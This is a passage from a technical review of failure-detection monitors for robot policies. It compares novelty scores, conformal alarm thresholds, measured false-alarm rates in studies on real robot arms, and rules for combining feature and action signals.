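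For the towel robot, the description might be "a white towel on a table" whether the lamp is bright or dim, so the score would stay the same. If somebody left scissors on the towel, the description should mention them and the score should rise.

A high score prompts a larger language model to judge whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, choose one of several prepared responses, such as landing a drone in a different place. Meanwhile, the controller keeps the robot able to carry out either the original plan or the alternatives. A small onboard computer calculated the score 20 times a second, 357 times faster than querying GPT-4, which implies about 18 seconds per query.

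Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on text-based scenarios, simulated and real drones, and simulated cars. They report that the fast score detected anomalies better than step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4, even with a fairly small language model. The tests covered unusual situations, such as burning debris on a landing site, but didn't measure how often a harmless change of light would alter the description.

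Like CLIP's training captions, descriptions leave out details that a policy may need, such as the exact position of the gripper or the camera. But "a green towel" may score as novel even though only the colour has changed. If the lighting is so bad that the vision model misdescribes the scene, the text score will also change.

### Appearance and content together

Crossing the two kinds of change gives four cases for a towel-folding robot.

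| | Familiar content | New content |
|---|---|---|
| Usual appearance | White towel under the usual lamps: no alarm needed | White T-shirt under the usual lamps: alarm wanted |
| Changed appearance | White towel under a dimmed lamp: alarm wanted only if the policy would fail | White T-shirt under a pink lamp: alarm wanted |

The next table gives the expected behaviour of each score in these four scenes. Entries marked R are based on measurements from a robot or a robot simulation, those marked P on measurements from photographs, and those marked I on inference. The measurements come from comparable cases, since nobody appears to have tested these exact scenes.

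| Score | Towel, usual lamps | Towel, dimmed lamp | T-shirt, usual lamps | T-shirt, pink lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Low (R) | High (R) | Uncertain (R, P) | High (P) |
| Nearest neighbours | Low (I) | High (P) | Uncertain (P) | High (P) |
| Reconstruction or density | Low (I) | High (R) | Uncertain (R) | High (I) |
| Energy from an object classifier | Low if "towel" is a known class (I) | Raised (P) | High only if no known class fits (I) | High (P) |
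| Distance between descriptions | Low (I) | Low if the wording stays the same (I) | High if the text mentions the T-shirt (R) | High if the text mentions the T-shirt (I) |

The entries for the dimmed lamp are based on strong digital alterations, not on real lamps. A slightly dimmer lamp might have little effect on the scores, especially if the reference data already include some variation in brightness. Camera position also matters. In LIBERO-plus, feature scores raised false alarms when the camera changed.

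Results conflict on how well the scores detect new content under ordinary light. The Mahalanobis distance flagged every box of unfamiliar size in Agia and colleagues' simulation, but it did poorly on the new classes in *ImageNet-OOD*. Reconstruction error is similarly unreliable, as Wang and colleagues' tests with blocked paths showed.

Detection is usually easier when appearance and content both change. Zhang and colleagues tested photographs of nature, textures and assorted objects, and measured average AUROCs of 0.902 for nearest neighbours, 0.895 for energy and 0.743 for the Mahalanobis distance. These figures partly reflect the choice of photographs, because they grouped the image collections by how easy each was to detect.

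For engineers, the most useful comparison is between the towel under a dimmed lamp and the T-shirt under the usual lamps. If the T-shirt gets the higher score in well under half of such pairs, the score mostly detects the change in lighting.

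## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Conformal prediction can set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, but only for new rollouts that resemble the calibration set. A 5% bound on false alarms needs at least 19 calibration rollouts, and it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

### From frames to rollouts

The simplest threshold is a percentile of the frame scores. If an engineer sets λ at the 99th percentile, a rollout of 300 frames has three crossings on average. If the crossings were independent, about 95% of successful rollouts would then contain a false alarm (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). For that figure to fall to 5%, only about one frame in 5,850 could cross the threshold. Fifty calibration rollouts contain 15,000 frames, so the threshold would depend on the two or three highest scores among them.

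In real video, crossings come in runs because neighbouring frames are similar. If the runs last ten frames on average, there are 0.3 runs per rollout, and about 26% of rollouts contain one. But correlation doesn't always reduce the share of rollouts with a false alarm. If the score peaks for three frames whenever the gripper closes on the towel, every successful rollout raises an alarm, even though those frames are only 1% of the rollout. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame can therefore mean almost any rate per rollout.

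A common remedy is to raise the alarm only after two consecutive frames exceed the threshold. If crossings were independent, this would cut the share of rollouts with a false alarm from 95% to about 3%. If crossings come in runs averaging ten frames, it cuts the share only from 26% to about 24%, because most runs are longer than one frame.

Another remedy is to sum the scores over a sliding window, as Römer and colleagues do. This greatly reduced false alarms compared with single-step scores and delayed detection only slightly. The best window length ranged from 1 to 50 policy steps, depending on the method. Random network distillation, used alone, did best with a window of 1, which means no summing. Römer and colleagues chose each window by its results on the test tasks, so engineers with a new robot would need separate data to choose one.

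A running total over the whole rollout, as in the box-closing study by Agia and colleagues, smooths the score even more. But the total keeps growing even when every frame looks ordinary. If ordinary frames score about 1 and the threshold is 330, any rollout longer than 330 frames sets off the alarm. Römer and colleagues found that running totals could improve accuracy but detected failures very late, mostly because failed rollouts last longer. Averaging over the whole rollout removes this effect of length, but the average is available only when the rollout ends.

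### A good ranking with frequent warnings

A monitor can rank frames very well and still warn constantly. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five simulated LIBERO tasks, with 100 rollouts per condition. They changed only the policy's input image, by adding a black rectangle, shifting the picture and filling the exposed edge with black, or rescaling the colour channels. The policy succeeded in 57 rollouts with clean images and in 17 with the rectangle.

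Their monitor is a supervised probe, not a novelty score. At each step, it estimates from a vector of the policy's internal activations whether failure is near. They trained it on rollouts with the black rectangle, using the last 20 steps before each failure as positive examples. Within failed rollouts of this kind, it separated the steps just before failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Without retraining, its AUROC on the shifted images was 0.689.

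The colour change caused no failures, so the probe had nothing to detect. This is strange because the policy failed 43 times on clean images, and Mahato and Ren don't explain it.

The threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores from a clean run. A warning required two consecutive scores above the threshold, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. Even so, the probe averaged 3.32 warnings per clean rollout.

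The threshold explains much of this. Warnings were active for 2.63% of the steps, which implies that a rollout lasted about 380 steps. A 95th-percentile threshold puts 5% of steps, about 19 per rollout, above it by construction. If the crossings had been independent, the two-in-a-row rule would have left only about one warning per rollout, so the crossings must have come in runs. The high AUROC is consistent with this because it compares steps only within failed rollouts, not clean ones.

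The figure of 3.32 isn't a false-alarm rate. Many clean rollouts fail, and Mahato and Ren don't report how many of the warnings came in the failed ones. The robot also executed a dummy action during each warning, which may have changed what happened next. Mahato and Ren counted the warnings on the same rollouts they used to set the threshold.

The AUROC also has weaknesses, because the training and test rollouts shared tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the failure times came from automatic rules that nobody had checked. Mahato and Ren therefore describe their result as separability in hindsight, not as prediction on new rollouts.

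### A bound for whole rollouts

Conformal prediction represents each rollout by a single number, its highest score, so it needs no conversion from frames to rollouts. A rollout raises an alarm exactly when this number exceeds λ. If the monitor sums scores over a window, the number is the rollout's highest window sum.

Suppose that engineers have the maxima of *n* successful calibration rollouts, and that the robot then completes one more. The rollouts are *exchangeable* if every order of the *n* + 1 rollouts is equally likely. The new maximum is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to *n* + 1, ignoring ties. If λ is the *k*-th smallest calibration maximum, the new rollout raises a false alarm only when its rank is above *k*, so

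*P*(false alarm) = (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1).

To keep this probability at or below a chosen level δ, engineers take

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Frames within a rollout can be as strongly correlated as they like, because the argument only compares whole rollouts.

With 10 calibration rollouts and δ = 5%, the formula gives *k* = 11, but there are only 10 maxima. The threshold must then be infinite to guarantee the 5% bound, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Using the highest maximum as the threshold guarantees only a bound of 1/11, or 9.1%. A finite threshold with a 5% bound requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least 19.

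The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 19 rollouts, λ is the highest of the 19 maxima. The actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 fall below the 90th percentile of the maxima that successful rollouts produce. For independent rollouts, the probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135. The table shows how this probability changes with more data.

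| Calibration rollouts | Threshold for a 5% bound | Average false-alarm rate | Probability that the actual rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Infinite | 0% | 0% |
| 19 | Highest maximum | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| 50 | Second highest | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 99 | Fifth highest | 5.0% | 2.5% |

The bound covers only false alarms. The infinite threshold in the first row satisfies any limit on false alarms, but it misses every failure because it never raises an alarm. To bound missed failures in the same way, engineers would need a set of failed rollouts, which these methods are meant to work without.

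*VLA-FAIL* uses 20 calibration rollouts and a 5% level, so the formula again sets the threshold at the highest of the rollouts' maximum scores. A single unusual success can therefore raise the threshold for the whole task. With π0.5, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance detected 3% of failures on a task with blocks and 1% on a kitchen task. With X-VLA, the same procedure detected every failure on the kitchen task and flagged 7% of successes. The paper attributes the low detection rates on some tasks to outliers in the small calibration sets.

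When two monitors are combined, the bound on false alarms depends on how they are combined. *VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm if either the feature distance or the action check crosses its threshold. If each is set at 5%, the pair can have a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. Guaranteeing 5% for the pair would mean setting each at 2.5%, which requires at least 39 calibration rollouts. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if both an observation score and an action score cross their thresholds, so their combined monitor keeps the bound of a single one but misses any failure that only one score detects.

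### Thresholds that follow the task

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most variable part of the task. Suppose the towel robot's score is normally about 2 while the arm approaches and about 10 while it grasps, with occasional peaks of 13. The threshold then has to be at least 13, so a score of 8 during the approach raises no alarm even though it is four times the usual value.

Both Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues therefore use a threshold that varies over time, called a *conformal band*. They split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the mean score μₜ at each time *t*, and can also give a scale *s*ₜ for how much the score normally varies at that time. Each rollout *j* in the second group then contributes one number, its largest scaled excess over the mean:

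*D*ⱼ = maxₜ (score of rollout *j* at time *t* − μₜ) / *s*ₜ.

(Xu and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, which would measure how far the score falls *below* the mean.) If *h* is the conformal threshold for these numbers, the alarm threshold at time *t* is

λₜ = μₜ + *h s*ₜ.

In the towel example, if the scale is 1 during the approach and 3 during the grasp, and *h* = 1.2, the threshold is 3.2 during the approach and 13.6 during the grasp, so the score of 8 now sets off the alarm. The guarantee still covers the whole rollout because *D*ⱼ is a maximum over time and the same ranking argument applies to it.

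Bands can also raise alarms much earlier. Xu and colleagues applied one to an action-based monitor that normally compares a running total with a constant threshold. On a simulated task where a robot places a square nut on a peg, the average detection time fell from step 352 to step 119. Successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, so the original alarm came too late to be useful.

However, splitting the data leaves fewer rollouts for the guarantee, since only the second group counts towards *n*. Xu and colleagues had more than 500 rollouts in this group for each simulated task with their faster policy, but only 12 to 23 on real robots. They set δ to 5% throughout, but a bound that low requires at least 19 rollouts, and five of the eight real-robot configurations had fewer. With 12, the smallest possible bound is 1/13, or 7.7%. They report that changing δ had little effect on real robots,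 because with so few rollouts the calibration quantile stays the same for small values of δ.

Römer and colleagues had only ten calibration rollouts for each real task and averaged their results over levels of δ from 1% to 10%. With ten rollouts, the conformal formula gives a finite constant threshold only at the 10% level. For a band, an even split would leave five rollouts to set the width, and the smallest possible bound would be 1/6, or about 17%. Their proof also requires the novelty score to be trained on separate rollouts, but they trained it on the calibration rollouts, which probably lowered the threshold and added false alarms.

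A band also relies on successful rollouts doing the same things at roughly the same times. If the robot misses the towel's corner and grasps it on the second attempt, the high scores of the grasp arrive when the band is set for a different part of the task, and may raise a false alarm. When rollouts differ in length, few calibration rollouts may be left to define the mean at late time steps. *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant threshold because rollout lengths varied widely on tasks such as one with a drawer.

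Römer and colleagues compared a band and a constant threshold with a simpler option that sets a separate threshold at each time step without taking a maximum over the rollout. The table shows results for their combined observation and action monitor, averaged over three simulated and two real tasks. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum rollout length.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes flagged | Detection time |
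|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Separate threshold per step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The separate thresholds detect the most failures and detect them earliest, and Römer and colleagues use them for their main results. But they control the false-alarm rate only at each step, which again doesn't determine the rate per rollout, and the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. The two conformal thresholds also flagged more than the intended 1 to 10% of successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues attribute this to many of the test rollouts being out-of-distribution, where the guarantee doesn't hold.

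### When the room or the camera changes

Exchangeability requires the new rollouts to come from the same process as the calibration rollouts, with the same policy, encoder, camera and mix of scenes. Suppose the calibration maxima lie between 8 and 12, so λ is 12. If moving the camera a few centimetres then adds 5 to every score, the maxima of successful rollouts will lie between 13 and 17, and every success will raise an alarm. The theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because the new rollouts aren't exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. A change that lowers the scores, such as a blank image that gives short feature vectors, would make the monitor miss failures.

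The condition can also fail without any obvious change, for example if all the calibration rollouts come from a single afternoon. If the monitor uses the policy's own encoder, retraining the policy also invalidates the threshold because it changes the features.

Even when exchangeability holds, the bound applies only to the average false-alarm rate over all successful rollouts. If 90% of those rollouts use white towels and 10% use grey ones, a monitor could flag half of the grey-towel rollouts and none of the white ones, and still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. A 5% bound for grey towels requires separate calibration on at least 19 successful grey-towel rollouts.

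The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a new room. Xu and colleagues tried calibrating a separate band for each setting and reusing the original one. The original band still worked after a simulated camera bump but did worse on real robots after changes to the scene. A separate band restores the guarantee if there are enough successful rollouts from the new setting, but the robot has to work there without a calibrated monitor until engineers collect them.

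## How often do the scores raise false alarms on real robots?

With thresholds set in familiar scenes, feature-based scores flagged about half or more of a robot arm's successful rollouts when there were new objects in the background. In some tests with unfamiliar towels, they flagged nearly all successful rollouts. A monitor tuned on known anomalies had a much lower false-alarm rate, about 7.5%, but that rate is per frame, not per rollout. Few studies report enough data to calculate a false-alarm rate.

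### New objects in the background

The clearest test comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026). A Franka FR3 arm had to put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on three others, or place a Lego brick in a drawer and close it. The researchers fine-tuned its policy, a fairly small vision-language-action model called SmolVLA, on 100 demonstrations of each task. They then added background objects that weren't in the demonstrations, such as fruit or a pan. The robot succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts.

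The tests covered two scores: logpZO, which measures the length of a noise vector from a flow network, and random network distillation (RND), which measures one network's error in imitating another. Both used features from a middle layer of the policy's vision-language model, so they depended on the instruction and the robot's state as well as the images. For each task, the threshold was the 90th percentile of the highest scores from ten successful rollouts without the new objects. The table gives averages over three different sets of ten rollouts.

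| Task | logpZO: failures detected | logpZO: successes flagged | RND: failures detected | RND: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 98% | 57% | 100% | 73% |
| Stacking bowls | 100% | 64% | 100% | 47% |
| Brick in drawer | 72% | 31% | 94% | 60% |
| Average | 90% | 51% | 98% | 60% |

Small calibration sets explain only some of the false alarms. Even in unchanged scenes, a threshold at the 90th percentile of ten maxima would trigger alarms in 9% to 18% of successful rollouts on average, depending on how the software interpolates between the two highest values.

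Two scores use the policy's actions. One compares successive action plans, and the other measures how much sampled plans vary. With the same calibration method, they flagged 17% and 15% of successes, which is within the expected range. The new objects therefore seem to have changed the features much more than the robot's behaviour. The action scores were poor monitors, though, because they detected only 4% and 22% of failures.

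The timing of the alarms also suggests that the scene itself caused them. On the stacking task, logpZO flagged failures after an average of 3% of the longest rollout's length. Rollouts lasted at most 500 steps, at 15 steps per second, so the average alarm came within about a second, which is hardly enough time for the arm to pick up the bowl, let alone drop it.

If the average rates applied to all 152 rollouts, logpZO raised about 60 correct alarms and 43 false ones. About 58% of flagged rollouts would then have failed, compared with 44% of all rollouts, so an alarm was still somewhat informative. For a policy that fails in only 5 of 100 attempts, the same rates would produce about 11 false alarms for every correct one.

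### Which changes cause the false alarms?

In the same study, Römer and colleagues also ran a larger simulated test on LIBERO-plus, with 1,800 rollouts across ten tasks and six kinds of change. They set the thresholds from 20 successful rollouts per task in unchanged scenes. Both scores detected at least 98% of failures under every kind of change.

| Change | Policy's success rate | logpZO: successes flagged | RND: successes flagged |
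|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 34% | 68% | 78% |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 69% | 67% |
| Background | 55% | 67% | 67% |
| Lighting | 60% | 73% | 71% |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Object layout | 64% | 50% | 57% |

The first four changes alter how the scene looks, and the scores flagged 67% to 78% of successes under them. The last two require different movements, but caused fewer false alarms (50% to 57%). An engineer would want fewer false alarms when only the scene's appearance changes. The appearance changes probably caused more because a change of light or camera position affects nearly the whole image, while a moved object affects only part of it.

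In the lighting rollouts, a logpZO alarm was only weak evidence of failure. The policy failed in 40% of all these rollouts and in about 48% of those that logpZO flagged.

A third test, Push-T, had no shift. In it, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. logpZO flagged 13% of successes and RND 14%, close to the 10% to 14% expected from 20 calibration rollouts, so the thresholds worked as intended here. But logpZO detected only about 19% of failures and RND about 15%, presumably because the policy was failing in scenes that looked familiar.

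Averaged over all three of the study's tests, including Push-T, the true negative rate was 58% for logpZO, 54% for RND and 81% for the researchers' own method, which measures how much two separately trained copies of the policy disagree. On the two tests with changed scenes, logpZO flagged about 57% of successes, RND 63% and the disagreement method 24%.

### Crumpled towels and green towels

Xu and colleagues tested eight scores on a pair of Franka arms. In the first task, the arms fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table. In the second, one arm sets a fallen cup upright while the other wipes up the spill with a towel. For the out-of-distribution tests, the folding task started with the red towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it, and the spill task used a green towel instead of the usual white or grey one.

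With thresholds from familiar scenes, most scores did worse in these tests. The true negative rate sometimes fell almost to zero, meaning nearly every successful rollout raised an alarm. Each test had 50 rollouts. The width of the threshold band came from 23 successful rollouts for folding and 16 for cleaning with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the robot performed worse in the new scenes even when it succeeded. Many successful rollouts were slow or jerky, and they suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That is plausible, but the test with background objects points to another possible cause of the false alarms. A green or crumpled towel can change the features from the first frame, before the robot has moved. Alarm times in the successful rollouts would help tell the two explanations apart, because jerky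 motion can't cause an alarm at the start.

In Xu and colleagues' table of success rates, the diffusion policy succeeded with the green towel in 52% of 50 rollouts and a flow-matching policy in 76%, although their text says the robot typically failed with it. A monitor that flagged every green towel would therefore have raised false alarms in more than half of the rollouts with either policy.

The main reported result for the real robot is a balanced accuracy of about 74%. It averages the results of the best novelty score in each setting, chosen after the results were known, so it doesn't describe any one monitor. This choice matters most in small tests, and the smallest had 20 rollouts with only two failures. If eight monitors flagged rollouts by tossing a coin, the best of them would average about 76% balanced accuracy in a test of that size. Luck matters much less in the tests with 50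 rollouts, which had up to 24 failures. The most consistent score was logpZO, which came first in 7 of 12 comparisons.

### What balanced accuracy leaves open

Balanced accuracy doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, but it does limit it. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so for a balanced accuracy *b*,

false-alarm rate ≤ 2(1 − *b*).

A balanced accuracy of 74% is therefore compatible with any false-alarm rate up to 52%.

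The same formula applies to a real-robot test by Park and colleagues, who ran π0.5 on a UFactory xArm 6. The policy succeeded in 61% of rollouts on a set of cube tasks and 64% on a set of kitchen tasks. The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy on tasks not used to fit them, followed by the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that accuracy.

| Score | Cubes | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 0.660, at most 68% | 0.837, at most 33% |
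| Mahalanobis | 0.681, at most 64% | 0.630, at most 74% |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.658, at most 68% | 0.644, at most 71% |
| RND | 0.547, at most 91% | 0.615, at most 77% |
| k-means | 0.472, no limit | 0.566, at most 87% |

Only logpZO on the kitchen tasks has a limit low enough to be informative. The actual rates may be well below these limits, because Park and colleagues averaged results over permitted false-alarm levels of 15%, 20% and 25%. On the cube tasks, the Mahalanobis monitor detected only 56% of failures and may have flagged 20% of successes.

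These results also don't transfer directly to a camera monitor, because the detectors used action features and examples of failure, as they did in the study's simulated tests.

### Counting frames instead of rollouts

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* reports a per-frame false-alarm rate for the Kinova arm that reaches for a door handle. For the nearest-neighbour score, the researchers fine-tuned an image network with the DINO method on 3,700 frames. They labelled another 692 frames, a fifth of which showed anomalies such as a hand covering the handle or the arm straying off course. They used these frames to choose the threshold that best balanced catching anomalies against avoiding false alarms.

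They then tested the monitor on 467 more frames, 96 anomalous and 371 ordinary. It flagged 82.3% of the anomalous frames, and 73.8% of all flagged frames were anomalous. These percentages correspond to 79 correct flags and 28 false ones, so the false-alarm rate was 28 out of 371, or 7.5%.

A low false alarm rate per frame can still mean false alarms in many rollouts. The monitor checks 15 frames a second, so a seven-second reach contains about 100 frames, and the monitor would falsely flag seven or eight of them on average. If these flags came in runs of ten, about half of all ordinary reaches would contain a false alarm. The run length is a guess, but the researchers did see false alarms when the arm's motion blurred the image, and blur usually affects several frames in a row.

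After each alarm, the robot paused for four or five seconds. If the anomaly persisted, it moved slightly, then went back to a new starting position as a last step. Over 20 trials with deliberate anomalies, it paused 48 times, for a total of about 11 seconds per trial. False alarms caused some of these pauses. The monitor was still worth having, because the robot succeeded in 15 of the 20 trials with it and in none without it.

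A second experiment was less conclusive. An xArm 6 controlled by Octo, a general-purpose policy, held an apple-like ball and tried to put it into a bowl. The researchers covered the camera, removed the bowl or turned the bowl upside down, then undid the change after five to eight seconds. The robot succeeded in 12 of 25 trials without the monitor and 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers didn't run the monitor in trials without anomalies on either robot, so the experiments don't show how often it would interrupt normal work.

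Evidence from mobile robots is more limited. Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for their trials on Spot. Wellhausen and colleagues' terrain test rejected 57% of safe ground, but that rate is per image patch, and a robot can often walk around a rejected patch.

### Why the rates differ

The type of shift has the clearest effect on the false alarm rate. In the 2026 study by Römer and colleagues, false alarm rates matched the calibration when nothing had changed and exceeded 50% under most changes of scene. The door-handle monitor's test was easier because its threshold was set on the same kinds of anomaly that appeared in the test.

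The same monitor can have a higher false-alarm rate when the policy is more capable. Suppose a monitor flags all 50 rollouts in new scenes and none of the 50 in familiar scenes. If a weak policy fails in every new scene and succeeds in every familiar one, the monitor has a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms. If a better policy also succeeds in 45 of the new scenes, the monitor raises the same alarms, but 45 of the 95 successes now count as false alarms, or 47%.

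The measured false-alarm rate can vary widely when too few rollouts are used for calibration. On the bowl-stacking task, logpZO's false-alarm rate averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across three calibration sets of ten successful rollouts each. The test rollouts were the same each time, so all the variation came from the choice of rollouts used to set the threshold.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of label. In the bowl experiment with Octo, the policy succeeded in 12 of 25 trials despite the anomalies and without any help. An alarm in any of those 12 trials would count as false under the rollout-based rates used in some studies, but a flag on an anomalous frame in the same trials would count as correct under the labels used in the door-handle test.

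The false alarm rate also depends on the score and its input. Römer and colleagues (2025) report that the k-means score labelled most rollouts as failures. They also warn that RND on raw images can raise many false alarms on real robots, because it can't separate visual noise from changes that matter to the policy.

Finally, the results depend on when rollouts stop, because failed rollouts usually last longer and give a monitor more time to raise an alarm. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a clock that uses no sensor data and raises an alarm when a rollout lasts longer than most or all of the successful calibration rollouts. In one pair of recordings of a real robot pushing a chair, the successful attempt ended at step 16, the clock's alarm was due at step 24, and the failed attempt ran until step 48.

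On the chair task as a whole, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 100%, compared with 97% for the combined monitor in the 2025 paper by Römer and colleagues. In 21 of 25 published sets of rollouts, duration alone could give a balanced accuracy of at least 76%. When Li and colleagues changed only the stopping rule in a test with 816 new episodes, the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 96.5%.

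A low false-alarm rate may therefore mean only that successful rollouts ended before the score would have raised an alarm. Duration can't explain alarms in the first second, such as those on the stacking task. But the scores could raise more false alarms on a robot that works continuously than short test rollouts suggest, because no early stop limits them.

### The measured rates side by side

The "at least" and "at most" values below come from balanced accuracy. The other rates were measured or were calculated from published counts and percentages.

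| Study and score | Robot and task | Test data | Threshold data | Change tested | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, logpZO | FR3 arm: bowls and a drawer | 152 rollouts, 85 successful | 10 familiar successes per task | New background objects | 90% of failures | 51% of successes |
| Römer and colleagues, RND | Same | Same | Same | Same | 98% of failures | 60% of successes |
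| Xu and colleagues, familiar-scene thresholds | Two Franka arms: towel folding, spill cleaning | 50 rollouts per setting | 16 or 23 familiar successes for the band's width | Crumpled towel with spatula; green towel | Varies by score | Nearly 100% of successes in the worst cases |
| Xu and colleagues, best score per setting | Same | 20 or 50 rollouts per setting | Familiar scenes or the test setting | Familiar, disturbed and new scenes | At least 48% of failures | At most 52% of successes |
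| Park and colleagues, logpZO on action features | xArm 6: kitchen tasks | Rollouts, 64% successful | Successful rollouts; detector also fitted with failures | Tasks not used to fit the detector | At least 67% of failures | At most 33% of successes |
| *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, nearest neighbour | Kinova Gen3 arm: door handle | 467 frames, 371 ordinary | 692 labelled frames, 20% anomalous | Covered handle, straying arm | 82% of anomalous frames | 7.5% of ordinary frames |
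| Wellhausen and colleagues, flow on colour and depth | ANYmal: choosing safe ground | About 500 safe and 500 unsafe patches | Set to catch 95% of unsafe test patches | New site and camera | 95% of unsafe patches | 57% of safe patches |

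## Can a monitor tell harmless novelty from novelty that makes the robot fail?

A monitor can only partly tell harmless novelty from novelty that makes the robot fail, and it needs more information than a novelty score provides. Adding a check on the policy's planned actions has reduced false alarms in some tests, but only when the monitor required both signals to agree before raising an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm on either signal catches more failures but also flags more successful runs. Detectors trained on recorded failures have been the most accurate, even on tasks they weren't trained on, but their results on real robots range from poor to very good.

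### Why novelty alone isn't enough

A robot can fail in a familiar scene and succeed in a novel one. In a simulated block-stacking task from the 2025 study by Römer and colleagues, the robot arm failed in 40% of 200 rollouts even though the blocks and target area matched the training data. It succeeded in 36% of 600 rollouts in which the blocks had different sizes and the target had moved.

A detector that flagged every changed setup and nothing else would catch 384 of the 464 failures in this test (83%), but it would also flag 216 of the 336 successes (64%), for a balanced accuracy of only 59%. The feature scores did better, at 69% to 75%, probably because a missed grasp produces unusual frames even in a familiar setup. On Push-T, the same detector would have a balanced accuracy of 56%, and the feature scores reached 55% to 58%.

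The cause of a failure can be invisible at first, as with the towel of heavier cotton. In one of the study's real tasks, a robot arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape, and the researchers sometimes rotated the rope around its own axis beforehand. The rotated rope looked the same but bent differently, so it moved back towards its old shape after the robot put it down. This caused two of the ten failures.

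### Two ways to combine signals

A monitor that also checks the planned actions can raise an alarm only when both signals cross their thresholds (an AND rule) or as soon as either one does (an OR rule). The table shows both rules for two invented signals that are statistically independent among failures and among successes.

| Monitor | Failures detected | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
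| Feature score | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Action score | 70% | 20% | 75% |
| Both must cross (AND) | 56% | 10% | 73% |
| Either may cross (OR) | 94% | 60% | 67% |

Here the action score alone does better than either combination. The detection rates of the two combinations always have the same sum as those of the two signals (56 + 94 = 80 + 70), and the same is true of the false-alarm rates. So if one combination's balanced accuracy is above the average of the two signals, the other's is below it by the same amount.

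The AND rule works best when failures trigger both scores and harmless novelty triggers only one. If the 70 failures flagged by the action score were all among the 80 flagged by the feature score, and the two scores flagged no successes in common, the AND rule would detect 70% of failures with no false alarms. The OR rule works best when the scores catch different failures but flag the same successes.

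### Requiring both signals

Römer and colleagues use the AND rule in a monitor called FIPER. Its feature score is random network distillation (RND) on the policy's own encoder, and its action score is an entropy. At each step, the policy samples 30 to 256 possible action sequences for the same observation. FIPER sorts the sampled hand positions for each future time step into bins, computes the entropy over the bins and adds up the results.

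Entropy is more useful than variance here because a task often allows several good actions. Suppose half of the sampled plans pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, but the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is 0.69. If the plans instead spread evenly over 16 bins between those two positions, the choice of action is less certain. The entropy rises to 2.77, but the standard deviation falls to about 6 cm.

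FIPER's simulated tasks were sorting blocks by colour, stacking blocks and Push-T, with 1,500 rollouts in total. Its real-world tasks were the rope pretzel and pushing a chair under a table, with 20 rollouts each, all from changed starting conditions. Each cell shows the share of failures detected, then the share of successes flagged.

| Task | RND alone | Action entropy alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
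| Sorting | 92% / 74% | 76% / 46% | 75% / 43% |
| Stacking | 98% / 58% | 84% / 39% | 84% / 38% |
| Push-T | 80% / 69% | 99% / 57% | 98% / 56% |
| Pretzel | 77% / 33% | 100% / 36% | 100% / 30% |
| Chair | 98% / 39% | 100% / 40% | 100% / 7% |
| Average | 89% / 55% | 92% / 44% | 92% / 35% |

FIPER flags far fewer successful rollouts than RND alone, but on the simulated tasks it flags only one to three percentage points fewer than action entropy alone. Most of its average improvement over action entropy comes from about four rollouts in the chair task, which had about 13 successes. Elapsed time alone could perfectly separate failures from successes on that task.

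The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the AND rule, because Römer and colleagues chose the best window and threshold type separately for each column. That is how FIPER could detect every pretzel failure while RND alone detected 77%. With the same settings, an AND rule can't detect more failures than any of its signals does alone.

They also compared the two rules more fairly, using the same type of threshold for both. The cells again show failures detected, then successes flagged, averaged over the five tasks.

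| Threshold | Either signal (OR) | Both signals (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 98% / 82% | 72% / 16% |
| Constant conformal threshold | 93% / 57% | 59% / 13% |
| Separate threshold per step | 100% / 95% | 91% / 35% |

With separate thresholds per step, requiring both signals lowered the false alarm rate by 60 percentage points and the detection rate by nine. With a constant threshold, the rates fell by 44 and 34 points. Balanced accuracy was higher under the AND rule in all three rows, so the rule did more than trade false alarms for missed failures. The share of failures it missed still varied widely, from 9% to 41%. Alarms also came later, after 30% of the maximum rollout length on average, compared with 18% for RND alone.

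An AND monitor can't catch more failures than its less sensitive signal does. In the 2026 tests with new background objects, pairing either weak action score with a feature score at the same thresholds would have kept false alarms to 17% or less but missed at least 78% of failures.

### Accepting either signal

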